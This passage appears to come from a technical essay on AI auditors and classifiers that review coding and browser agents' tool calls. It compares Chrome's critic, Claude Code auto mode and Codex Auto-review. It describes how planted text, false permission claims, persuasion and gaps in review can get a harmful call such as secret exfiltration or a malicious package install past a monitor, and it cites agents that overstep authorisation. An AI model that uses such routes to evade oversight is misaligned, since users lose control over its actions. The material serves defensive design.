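A false statement of fact can also mislead a much stronger model. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for an item's colour code and supplied a record with the wrong code. The model could answer that it had too little evidence. When the request announced the records in advance, Opus 5 gave the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the code appeared in a tool result and in all 60 when it appeared in ordinary text. In an earlier version of the task, it gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials with a plain tool result and in 15 of 24 when the result had extra fields, including one that marked the claim as unchecked.

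In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a reliable tool for checking the code. Opus 5 used the tool in all 144 trials and never adopted a wrong code in the 96 trials that contained one. The instructions also differed between the runs, so the improvement may not come entirely from the tool. The evidence is also limited to one researcher's artificial lookup task, in which Opus 5 answered a question rather than audited a call. Still, the result supports countering false claims in untrusted data by giving the auditor a source that the data's writer doesn't control. For call C, that could be the project's own list of required packages.

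### Shifting the auditor's standard

An auditor may reject the instructions and claims in untrusted text and still judge the call more leniently because of how the text is written. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested seven forms of persuasive language in flawed solutions to problems. The language did not improve the solutions, but every judge in the study was vulnerable to it. In some comparisons, it made a judge that had preferred the better solution switch to the worse one.

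Extra text can change a model's verdict even when it isn't persuasive. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models, which classify requests and replies as safe or unsafe. It gave each guard the same 6,795 harmful requests with and without harmless Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages changed an average of 10.9% of the verdicts on requests, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. For replies, 8.4% of the verdicts changed. Adding just one passage caused most of the effect, and randomly chosen passages changed verdicts too. More reasoning effort and a prompt that took account of the extra context helped only slightly.

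Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, changed one sentence in the judge's instructions that described what would happen to the evaluated model after the verdict. When the sentence linked high scores to wide deployment, the share of subtly harmful replies that DeepSeek-R1-32B flagged as unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. A keyword search found no mention of the sentence in the model's written reasoning. Across three judges, 58 of 72 comparisons showed fewer unsafe verdicts or no change, a count that somewhat overstates the pattern because it includes ties. An attacker normally can't edit the auditor's instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed. But it suggests that a developer cannot rely on the auditor's explanation to reveal what influenced it.

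An agent that can argue with the auditor can also influence it after the verdict. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) challenged the verdicts of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 100 pairs of answers. The judges were highly stable when asked the same question again, but they reversed 49% of their verdicts when a challenge favoured the other answer. Appeals to expert authority were the most effective. In a second test, the challenge favoured an answer chosen independently of the first verdict. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but showed no overall shift towards the favoured answer, so the pressure apparently made them less stable without reliably steering them. Both models are old by now, and newer ones may be more resistant to pressure.

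### Sharing the agent's mistakes

If planted text caused the agent to propose a harmful call, that text has already misled one language model by the time the auditor reviews the call. An auditor with training similar to the agent's is more likely to make the same mistake than an unrelated model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a model judge and the model it was grading agreed on a wrong answer, the judge marked the answer correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the judge's own provider.

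Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for equally correlated errors gives

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5,

so the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

An example with invented error rates shows what the same correlation could do to an agent and its auditor. Suppose that a certain kind of planted text misleads each of them 10% of the time. If p and q are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation, the probability that it misleads both is

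pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

If untrusted text misleads the agent 10% of the time and the auditor 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, it misleads both 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.21 between their errors, that rises to about 2.9%. The auditor then fails in about 29% of the cases where the text has misled the agent, rather than 10%. An auditor that looks reliable in separate tests could therefore do much worse on the calls it actually receives.

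Choosing an auditor from another company probably helps, but only to some extent. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from different providers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between judges that were built quite differently. All of this evidence concerns ordinary mistakes in answering and grading, so errors caused by planted text could be more or less correlated.

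### Why the auditor should not ignore the data

The developer shows the auditor the issue because its content should sometimes change the verdict. Withholding the issue, or training the auditor to disregard it, would stop it from influencing the auditor directly but would also prevent these justified changes. For example, if the crash report shows that the parser needs a missing component, and the package supplies that component, installing the package is reasonable. If the package has nothing to do with the crash, the auditor should deny the call. Harmless work often depends on tainted data in this way. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) found that when a legitimate action needed a value from a tool, the user's request was the dominant evidence in only 16.7% of cases.

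An auditor thus needs two properties that can conflict. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, call them invariance and sensitivity. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on an item x, and let T(x) be the item after an edit. Then

- invariance S is the probability that J(T(x)) = J(x) when the edit should not matter;
- sensitivity R is the probability that J(T(x)) ≠ J(x) when the edit should change the verdict.

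An auditor that denies everything has perfect invariance (S = 1) but R = 0. An auditor that changes its verdict after every edit has R = 1 and S = 0. Both average 0.5, so a single combined score cannot distinguish them.

Chen and colleagues measured invariance and sensitivity in seven judges that decided whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Three people determined which edits strengthened a claim. The judges scored 0.945 for invariance but only 0.319 for sensitivity, so they missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. Extending a claim to a new domain changed 44.5% of the verdicts, while removing a hedge such as "may" changed only 21.0%. Scientific claims are very different from tool calls, but a developer who tests only for resistance to irrelevant text could easily choose an auditor that overlooks relevant text too.

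### A paired test for call C

A paired test measures how the facts and the issue's wording each affect the auditor's verdict by changing one at a time. The developer first keeps the facts fixed, adds instructions or claims of authority to the wording, and counts how often the verdict changes. Each change means one of the two verdicts is wrong. The developer then keeps the wording fixed and changes a fact that should alter the verdict. In this case, an unchanged verdict is an error. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes both kinds of edit in its tests of model judges.

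For call C, the developer could build 100 pairs of test projects. In one project of each pair, the package is the missing component, and in the other it is a malicious program. The auditor can see the project's list of required packages, which includes only the genuine one. No maintainer has given special permission in any project, so a claim of permission in the issue is always false. The developer would then test three versions of each issue: plain, with an instruction to the reviewer, and with a claim of permission. All the figures in this table are invented.

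| Wording of the issue | Genuine packages approved | Malicious packages approved | Verdicts on malicious packages that differ from the plain version | Pairs with both verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80 | 10 | – | 72 |
| With an instruction | 81 | 12 | 4 | 71 |
| With a claim of permission | 92 | 45 | 37 | 49 |

The developer also needs to run the plain version twice to see how many verdicts change by chance. Suppose 4 of the 100 verdicts on malicious packages change in the second run. The instruction then has no measurable effect, and a developer who tested only instructions would conclude that the auditor was robust. The claim of permission changes 37 verdicts, 36 of them from denial to approval. It also raises the approval of genuine packages from 80 to 92, so a developer who measured only usefulness would see an improvement.

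The developer should count individual verdict changes as well as totals, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. She et al. similarly separate changes that correct a verdict from changes that spoil one. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also measures how often the judge's stated reason mentions the cue that the testers changed. A low figure would mean that the developer can't rely on the auditor's explanations and needs to compare its verdicts.

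The last column guards against an auditor that simply denies everything, which would get none of the 100 pairs right.

The approvable set S(u, t) depends on t, so the results hold only for the kinds of text that the developer includes. The test also depends on the list of required packages. Without it, a stranger could invent a crash report that matches the malicious package, and the auditor would receive the same evidence in both projects of a pair. Even complete resistance to instructions and persuasion would not then help it give different verdicts.

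## Auditors that do not see the tainted content

A developer can prevent most of these influences by never giving the auditor the untrusted text. Google's Chrome browser and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, both take this approach. Their auditors compare a proposed action with the user's request, without access to the web page, email or bug report that led the agent to propose it. Both products review actions whether or not the agent has read anything untrusted, so the review doesn't depend on taint labels.

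### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Chrome's agent performs tasks on websites, such as finding a T-shirt and adding it to a shopping cart. A planner model reads the pages and chooses each click, text entry or navigation. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, considers the planner inherently vulnerable to prompt injection because it has to read untrusted pages. Chrome therefore checks each action before carrying it out:

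1. The planner proposes an action.
2. The User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini, receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content.
3. The critic decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal, and approves or vetoes it.
4. Chrome carries out an approved action. After a veto, the planner receives feedback and makes a new plan.

If text planted in a product review leads the planner to propose opening the user's webmail, the critic compares that action with the user's request for a T-shirt. It can veto the action without any information about why the planner proposed it.

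According to Parker, the critic "cannot be poisoned directly from the web". It could still be poisoned indirectly, because the planner reads the page before producing the action. Parker doesn't specify which details count as metadata. If they include a link's address or the text the agent would type into a form, some of the metadata may come from the page.

A variant of the critic controls which websites the agent can use. Browsers separate sites by origin, which is roughly the site's address, and normally stop one origin from reading another's data. An agent logged in to several sites could carry data between them. Chrome's design therefore gives each task one list of origins that the agent may read and another of origins where it may also click and type. When the planner tries to visit a new origin, the variant judges whether the site is relevant to the task before Chrome adds it to a list.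 The same check applies when a page sends the browser to a new origin by itself. The first release had only the list of origins where the agent may also click and type.

Even visiting a relevant site can leak information, because a model can put private data in the web address. Ordinary code therefore restricts model-written addresses to known public ones. Chrome also tries to ask the user before purchases, messages and other consequential actions, so the critic's approval alone isn't enough for those. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the same isolated critic eight months later, again with human approval for high-stakes steps. Neither Parker nor Berschadski reports how often the critic makes mistakes.

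### What auto mode's classifier receives

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026. A second Claude model, called the classifier, reviews actions that the user would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose, the descriptions that the agent attaches to its calls, and all tool results. For issue 41, the classifier would receive the request "fix issue 41" and the agent's edits and commands, but not the text of the issue.

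Removing tool results keeps planted text out of the auditor's input. Anthropic removes the agent's prose because the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. AgentBouncer's arbiter does receive the agent's explanation.

The classifier receives the agent's earlier calls because an agent can write a script in one call and run it in the next. The command that runs the script doesn't show what the script does, so Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge the script's contents from the earlier call.

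This makes the approvable set less predictable than the set S(u) of an auditor that sees only the request and the current call. If h stands for the earlier calls, the set becomes

S(u, h) = {a : the auditor approves a, given u and h}.

The agent chose some of the calls in h after reading the stranger's text t, so t can affect the set indirectly. A developer who has tested the classifier with one history cannot be sure of its verdict with a different history. But an auditor without the history would have to approve or deny scripts blindly, which seems worse.

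The current documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, describes a slightly different input. Claude Code now leaves out read-only lookups, such as file searches, and adds CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the agent also reads. A line such as "never force push" in that file restrains both models, but anyone who can edit the file can also give both models instructions. That could include a contributor whose changes the project accepts, though not a stranger who only files an issue. The classifier's own rules are better protected. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier ignores rules stored in the project's settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise supply its own exceptions.

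Each review also covers only part of the conversation. If the user wrote "don't push" early in a long session and Claude Code later condensed the conversation, the classifier might not receive that instruction. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen. The documentation's statement that tool results are removed applies to the review requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review calls as part of the agent's own model requests, and the statement may not cover those reviews.

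### Which calls skip the classifier

The classifier protects the user only from calls that reach it. Claude Code uses fixed rules to decide which calls those are.

| Call | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | Runs without review, though the first read outside the project normally prompts the user |
| Editing a file inside the project | Runs without review, unless the file is on a protected list that includes Git's own data and shell startup files |
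| A command that matches one of the user's narrow allow rules | Usually runs without review |
| A call that matches a deny rule or an ask rule | Claude Code refuses the call or asks the user |
| Other shell commands, web requests, external tools, edits outside the project, starting a subagent | The classifier decides |

File reads change nothing, and the user can inspect and reverse edits with version control, so Anthropic saves resources by not reviewing either. But reads can bring tainted data into the context, and an unreviewed edit can contain a mistake or something worse. The approach assumes that serious harm requires a later call that the classifier reviews.

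Allow rules weaken that assumption. Many users have rules that permit any shell command or any Python script, and Claude Code suspends these in auto mode because they would let nearly everything bypass the classifier. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run the project's tests. Anthropic's guide warns that even a narrow rule can let a destructive argument through. It describes a setting that sends almost all shell commands to the classifier, which adds some delay.

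In an option called Code Mode, the agent writes a program that calls several tools. The classifier reviews the program once, before it starts, and doesn't review the individual calls inside it. It therefore has to judge those calls before the program has fetched the data they will use.

### Anthropic's comparison of inputs

Anthropic tried other inputs before settling on user messages and tool calls. The tests used overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, such as by using a password it happened to find.

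Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier perform worse. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less chance to affect the decision. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that the user had plainly requested. For example, if a user asks the agent to delete a branch, a classifier that isn't shown the request sees only the deletion and has no explanation for it.

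This is useful but thin evidence against giving an auditor everything available. Anthropic gives no figures for the comparison, and the set of real overeager actions in the same article contains only 52 cases. Anthropic added prose and tool results together, so the harm might have come mostly from one of them. The comparison also didn't measure prompt injection. For injection, the case for removing tool results rests on the simpler argument that instructions and false claims can't influence a model that never receives them.

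*MobileGrail* (2026) provides independent evidence that an auditor needs to know the task. It describes a small guard model for agents that operate phone apps. When the researchers removed the task context from the guard's input, its false-alarm rate on harmless runs rose from 20.5% to 31.9%. They also built 35 pairs of cases in which the agent took the same action, once with the user's authorisation and once without. The guard judged both cases correctly in 22 pairs with the full input and in 7 without the task context.

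Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the guard also missed more unsafe actions when it wasn't shown the task. The difference isn't surprising, because an auditor that doesn't know what the user wanted has to judge an action by how it looks. A cautious auditor will block too much, and another may approve harmful actions that look routine.

### Tainted text in the call's arguments

The classifier still receives whatever the agent copies from issue 41 into the arguments of its calls, such as a code comment or a commit message. But the stranger has much less influence over it than over an auditor that reads the issue, because the agent first has to reproduce the text in a call. Some calls, such as a command to delete a named file, have little room for that text, though a call that sends an email may contain several paragraphs. A developer could reduce the risk further by giving the auditor only a summary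 of fixed fields, such as the recipient's address and the number of attachments, but the auditor could not then notice a password in the body of the email.

An auditor can judge the action correctly and still let wrong content through. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a supplier's report and email the summary to a colleague. Planted text in the report causes the agent to state the wrong price. The recipient and purpose match the request, so an auditor that can't read the report has no way to detect the error.

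The same gap appears when ordinary code does the checking. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a monitor that limits an agent to a fixed set of permitted actions. Of 156 attacks, 2 succeeded against one small Qwen model and 12 against another, all on a single task in which the attack falsified the content of a permitted action. The paper recommends asking a person to check content when the context is tainted, although this advice is based partly on simulated human decisions.

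### Values that the auditor cannot trace

Without tool results, the auditor also can't determine where a value came from. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" on a computing cluster and the user never mentioned that name, the auditor can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and accepts it in exchange for resistance to injection.

In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the problem arose without an attacker. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block such a call because the job might belong to somebody else. The block is sensible, but it would also stop an agent that had identified the right job. The user then has to name the job or approve the call.

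Ordinary code can sometimes check a value's origin without showing the auditor the surrounding text. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, the tool that fetches web pages accepts an address only if it has already appeared in the user's message, a search result or a page the tool fetched earlier, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The tool rejects addresses that appear only in the agent's own output, so an agent can't put a secret into a newly invented address and fetch it. An accepted address may still be untrustworthy, because it can come from a stranger's web page.

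The record of calls can reveal that something is untrusted. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, quotes one of auto mode's default rules from March 2026. Under this rule, if the agent downloaded an outside code repository earlier in the session, the classifier should treat the code as untrusted even though it is now on the user's disk. This resembles label propagation, but it works only when the call shows where the data came from. Willison remains unconvinced by injection defences that rely on AI because their behaviour isn't deterministic, a problem that removing tainted text from the input doesn't solve.

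### Checks when work passes to a subagent

An agent can give part of its task to a subagent, which is another agent with its own context. Suppose the main agent reads issue 41 and tells a subagent to install the package that the issue names. This instruction appears in the subagent's session where the user's message would normally be. A classifier that reviewed only this session would treat the instruction as the user's request u and judge the installation against it, even though the tainted main agent wrote it.

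Claude Code therefore has the classifier review the instruction before the subagent starts. The real user's request is still available then, so the classifier can detect that the main agent added the installation and block the subagent from starting. While the subagent works, its calls go through the same rules and reviews as the main agent's.

The classifier reviews the work again when the subagent finishes, because the subagent may have read planted text while working. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code puts a warning at the top of the subagent's report but still delivers it to the main agent. This check is weaker than the first, which can stop the work.

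The checks at both ends are also an exception to the rule against showing the classifier an agent's prose. An agent that has read tainted data may have written the instruction, and the review also includes the subagent's final report, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Either text could repeat what a stranger wrote. A mistake about the report does limited harm, because the main agent's later calls must still pass the usual checks. A mistake about the instruction is more serious, because every later review of the subagent will treat that instruction as the user's request.

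### Facts from trusted lookups

An auditor that doesn't read tool results may miss ordinary facts as well as hostile text. When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if it didn't know enough about the user's environment. For example, pushing code to a team's private repository may be routine, but pushing it to a public one would publish it, and the command may look identical in both cases.

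The remedy is to have trusted software look up the fact and pass the answer to the auditor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company strengthened auto mode's classifier after Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested it with synthetic attacks. Anthropic mainly gave the classifier more information about the environment, including the visibility of repositories and the state of Git, the program that tracks changes to code. It also added rules about handling data. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but how much the lookups contributed is unknown.

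In the Git check, for example, Claude Code itself runs `git status` before the agent runs a command that would discard unfinished work. It then tells the classifier whether the project contains staged, modified or untracked work, including untracked files that the project's settings normally hide. The classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account, and the report can't contain a stranger's instructions.

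If f stands for the facts from trusted lookups, the approvable set becomes S(u, h, f). Adding f can help the auditor distinguish harmful calls from harmless ones without giving the stranger a new way to influence the verdict. This holds only if the stranger can't change the facts, directly or through the agent. Claude Code follows this principle for remotes, the addresses to which Git sends code. The classifier trusts the remotes that existed when the session started, but not those the agent adds or changes later.

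The results of lookups don't always reach the classifier. The August announcement states that the classifier checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted, but according to Anthropic's configuration guide, it assumes a repository is private unless the repository's address and name, or evidence in the conversation, indicate otherwise. In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, the classifier receives a user's message calling the repository public, but not the output of a command the agent runs to check the repository's visibility. If the classifier wrongly assumes a repository is private, it could approve the publication of private material.

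Administrators can give the auditor more facts by describing the company's trusted repositories, storage and domains in plain language. Developers can also write a small program, called a hook, that runs after a tool call and attaches a note for the auditor. The note might say that the agent created job abc123 in this session, which would settle who owns the job. The hook has to rely on trustworthy records, because copying the tool's output into the note would put untrusted text back into the auditor's input.

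### The three calls for issue 41

For call A, the push to the working branch, the classifier receives "fix issue 41", the agent's edits and the push command. Claude Code allows the edits without review because they are inside the project. The classifier should approve the push because its default rules allow pushes to the repository where the agent is working. It can check the edits for obvious dangers, such as code that would send passwords elsewhere. But without the crash report and the test results, it may well miss a subtly harmful change to the parser.

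The design works best for calls like call B, which sends the file of secrets to an outside address. Anthropic uses nearly the same example to argue that the classifier rarely needs tool results, because sending secret settings to an external site doesn't serve the user's request, whatever text prompted the agent to do it. Under the default rules, the classifier should also never approve data theft, even if the user asks for it. The classifier could still fail to recognise the file as secret or the address as external.

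For call C, which installs the package named in the issue, the auditor can use the project's list of required packages as a trusted fact. Claude Code's default rules let the agent install packages that the project already declares, so the classifier can approve a listed package without reading the issue. In the earlier paired test, the list contained only the genuine package, so this kind of auditor could give both correct verdicts under all three wordings. The list must date from before the agent read the issue, or come from someone who checked it, because otherwise the tainted agent could have changed it.

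Call C is difficult to judge when the project hasn't declared the package, because the classifier then can't distinguish a genuine package from a malicious one. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user agrees, so it should deny the installation in either case. The programmer can look up the package and name it in a new message, and the classifier can then treat the installation as the user's decision. This keeps the stranger's explanation out of the auditor's input, but the programmer has to do the checking that the auditor was supposed to spare them.

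## Auditors that read the tainted content

OpenAI gives the auditor in Codex most of what Anthropic withholds from its classifier. When Codex's Auto-review considers a call prompted by issue 41, it normally receives the issue's text and the user's request. It can therefore compare the agent's reasons with their source, but it is also directly exposed to the stranger's text.

### How Codex Auto-review works

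By default, the Codex sandbox lets the agent read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but not use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, describes what happens when the agent needs more than that:

1. The agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary, for example to download something.
2. Codex sends the request to a separate reviewer agent instead of stopping for a person.
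3. The reviewer receives the exact request and a compact transcript. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the updates that the agent showed the user, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs. It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning.
4. The reviewer can look for missing information with read-only checks, though it rarely does.
5. The reviewer approves or denies the request and gives its reasons. After a denial, the agent has to find a materially safer approach or ask the user, and repeated denials end its turn.

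According to Trębacz and colleagues, the agent doesn't review its own requests because OpenAI trains it to complete tasks, so it may treat the boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

An action goes to the reviewer only if it would cross the sandbox boundary, regardless of what the agent has read. An agent that has read issue 41 can still edit the parser inside the sandbox without review. Calls A, B and C all need the network, so each would go to the reviewer unless a fixed rule had already settled it. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use, 720 of 10,000 actions reached the reviewer and the rest ran inside the sandbox.

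According to OpenAI (2026), the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorised them. It has to find that authorisation in a transcript that also contains strangers' text. The set of actions it can approve is S(u, h, m, t), where m is the agent's visible updates and explanations. The stranger writes t and can influence the earlier calls h and the messages m through the agent.

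No test can cover every possible t, so any firm limit has to come from ordinary code. Internally, OpenAI uses a network policy that allows familiar destinations, blocks some others and requires approval only for the rest. If the address in call B is on the blocked list, the reviewer cannot let the secrets out, even if the issue misleads it. The list partly serves the same purpose as a mandate in APPA.

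### Changes to the reviewer's input

The reviewer has limited room for the transcript. *Add guardian approval MVP*, the code change that introduced the reviewer under the name "guardian", supplied a limited amount of recent conversation and tool results, with a marker wherever Codex had shortened something. Lin reports in *fix(guardian): don't throw away transcript when over budget* that if the user's messages alone exceeded the limit, Codex discarded the whole transcript, and the reviewer could lose the recent tool call and result that explained a network request. Codex now keeps a shortened transcript instead, but in a long session the crash report could still be missing from it by the time the agent asks for the package.

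The reviewer also receives the agent's own explanation. Codex used to insert it both as free text and in a field of the structured request. Cunningham's *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* kept only the field, which makes it easier to see who wrote the explanation, although it still comes from a tainted agent.

Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists two relevant changes in the 18 November version. The first reserves space in the reviewer's context for selected execution results, which suggests that OpenAI still wants the reviewer to see tool output. The second reuses the reviewer's history for some later reviews. If that history includes untrusted text, a misleading passage could affect more than one verdict. The notes give each change a single line, so its exact effect is unclear.

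Organisations can also replace part of the reviewer's policy, and individual users can supply their own unless an administrator has set one. Two companies using Auto-review may therefore get different verdicts on the same call.

### What the content can settle

A user's request often leaves out details that the auditor needs. AmPermBench (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests Claude Code's auto mode with 128 prompts in which the user's intent is clear but the exact target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk isn't. Sometimes the missing detail is in a document that the user mentioned. If the user writes "pay the attached bill", an auditor that can't read the bill sees a payment to an unfamiliar account. An auditor that can read it can compare the amount and account number, although a match doesn't prove that the bill is genuine.

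Reading the content also lets the auditor see how much the user delegated. OpenAI wants Auto-review to stop the agent from following instructions in untrusted content when they conflict with the user's. Auto-review can't forbid every instruction in that content, because the programmer told the agent to act on the stranger's request to repair the parser. An auditor that reads issue 41 can distinguish that request from an unrelated demand in the same text.

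Reading the tainted content also helps an auditor trace where a value came from. Anthropic's classifier couldn't tell where the name "job abc123" came from. An auditor that sees the cluster's list of jobs can check whether the job exists and, if the list includes owners, whether it belongs to the user.

An auditor that sees only the agent's calls may also be unable to read the scripts those calls run. Claude Code's classifier can read a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, but not one that was already in the project or came in a download.

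*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a review system that Cursor, a coding software company, launched in June 2026. Auto-review uses a small classifier agent that can read, search and list files in the workspace. If the parent agent tries to run `python script.py`, the classifier can open the script before it decides. It then considers whether the user's request justifies the action, and is more cautious when the stakes are higher. The classifier uses the parent agent's existing connection because a separate request would delay every reviewed call.

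Gomes and McPeak don't specify whether the classifier also receives web pages and other tool results, so the classifier may read less than Codex's reviewer. But a file in the workspace can also contain untrusted text, so an auditor that starts with only trusted input can taint its context by opening one.

Cursor tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from its developers' sessions and on synthetic cases, some of which involved untrusted instructions. Cursor also ran cases repeatedly to look for unstable verdicts. If the classifier allowed the same action six times and blocked it four, the developers usually took this as a sign that the policy or prompt was too vague and tightened it.

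### Call C with and without the issue

Suppose someone reports in issue 41 that the parser crashes because a component is missing, and names a package that supplies it. The agent tries to download the package, but the sandbox blocks it. Codex's reviewer then receives the programmer's request, the crash report, the installation command and the agent's explanation. The reviewer could accept the report without checking it, or read the parser's code to see whether it uses that component.

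The table compares the verdicts expected from each approach. The second column follows Claude Code's default rules. Nobody has tested call C on either product, and any of these verdicts could differ from a real model's.

| The package | Auditor without the issue | Reviewer that accepts the report | Reviewer that checks the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine and already declared by the project | Approves | Approves | Approves |
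| Genuine but undeclared | Denies | Approves | Approves |
| Malicious, and the parser doesn't use such a component | Denies | Approves | Denies |
| Malicious, but it claims to supply a component that the parser uses | Denies | Approves | May approve |

Reading the issue improves the verdict only for the genuine, undeclared package. Even there, most of the benefit comes from the project's code, which an auditor could inspect without seeing the issue. The auditor mainly uses the crash report to decide where to look, which helps in a large project but doesn't require believing the report. Codex's reviewer rarely makes checks of its own, so its verdicts may often resemble the third column more than the fourth.

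As with the list of required packages, the auditor should check the code as it was before the agent read the issue. For the last row, it would also need to establish who publishes the package and what the package contains, which it can't do from the issue or the parser's code.

Reading the untrusted text lets the auditor compare the edit in call A with the crash report and the test results, so it is more likely to notice a change that doesn't fix the crash. For call B, the issue adds almost nothing useful. A developer could therefore show the auditor untrusted text only for calls where the text might legitimately change the verdict.

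### Marking untrusted text

An auditor that reads the tainted content must be able to distinguish untrusted text from the rest of its input. The simplest method puts markers before and after the untrusted text. A more thorough method changes the text throughout, for example by inserting a special character between words, so that the marking continues through a long passage. Researchers call these methods spotlighting.

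Codex puts markers around the transcript it gives the reviewer to separate it from the reviewer's instructions. But the transcript contains both the programmer's words and untrusted text from strangers, so the reviewer also needs each item labeled with its author.

Such marks show where a statement came from, but the auditor still has to decide how much to trust it. In the tests by Hu and Bronder, a note that a claim was unverified or unchecked made some models more cautious but barely affected others.

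Marks can also disappear when the agent repeats the text. If the agent reads the false claim that the maintainers approved the package, it may write "The maintainers have approved this dependency" in an update to the user. Codex passes such updates to the reviewer, which could then receive the claim twice, once as tool output and once in the agent's words, and the second version looks like independent confirmation. Removing the agent's prose, as Anthropic does, would prevent this even in an auditor that reads tool results.

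### Treating the text as evidence

Under its early instructions, Codex's reviewer had to treat the transcript, the tool results and the proposed action as untrusted evidence. It also had to ignore any text meant to change its policy or force an approval, and be more cautious when Codex had left something out. If issue 41 contains an order to approve the package, the reviewer should treat the order as a fact about the issue and perhaps as a sign of an attack.

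This addresses the risk that the reviewer will obey the untrusted content, but not the risk that it will believe false claims in it. The same instructions told the reviewer to use the transcript to establish what the user wanted and had authorised. A reviewer could follow them carefully and still mistake a stranger's claim that the user gave permission for permission from the user. Telling the reviewer to accept only verified authorisation may help, though that instruction had uneven effects in Hu's tests.

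A lecture from UT Austin objects that a prompt-only defence "asks the attacked component to police itself". This applies a little less to Codex, because the reviewer is separate from the agent and makes only read-only checks. But it reads the same hostile text, and its resistance to that text depends on how well it follows a written warning. The lecture recommends recording where text came from, keeping the task separate from retrieved content and pausing when instructions conflict. Ordinary code can do the first two without relying on the model's judgement.

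### Training models to rank sources

Developers also train models to give some sources more authority than others. Under OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, a developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text from tools has no authority of its own. Developers train the model on conversations in which lower-ranked text conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, and reward it for following the higher-ranked instruction. A well-trained auditor should disregard a command in issue 41 even if its prompt doesn't specifically warn about such commands.

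How the auditor's input is arranged affects how much this training helps. Early versions of Codex's reviewer received their policy in a developer message and the material for review in a user message, so the policy outranked everything in the transcript. But the programmer's request and the stranger's issue were both quoted in that user message and therefore had the same rank. The reviewer had to rely on marks inside the transcript to tell them apart.

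Codex handles user overrides more securely. When a user overrides a denial, Codex adds a developer-level note approving that exact action for one retry, and the reviewer considers the action again. Untrusted text can imitate the note's wording but normally can't appear at the developer level. If every real permission came through a channel that tool results can't write to, an auditor could ignore claims of permission anywhere else.

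Experiments by Zverev and colleagues found mixed evidence for training alone. Even a model that ranks commands perfectly can still treat a false crash report as true.

### Using a stronger model

At its release, Auto-review used GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low level of reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risks and at working out what the user intended. An auditor that misunderstands the request may approve an action the user never wanted, even if it recognises the danger.

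*Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026) reports that on 16 April 2026 a programmer replaced the fixed model name in the reviewer's code with a new identifier, "codex-auto-review". It presents the change as part of a shift towards specialised models, which seems premature because two weeks later OpenAI still described the reviewer as GPT-5.4 Thinking. The change does mean that the choice of reviewer is no longer tied to the name of a general model. A company that measured the reviewer's reliability in April should therefore repeat its tests, because the same name may now refer to a different model.

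Small models are cheaper and faster, which matters because the agent waits for each verdict. But Gomes and McPeak found that less reasoning didn't always save time, because a model that had trouble understanding the policy or the tool call sometimes used more time and tokens and reached a worse answer. Cursor settled on a small model with enough reasoning to avoid this problem.

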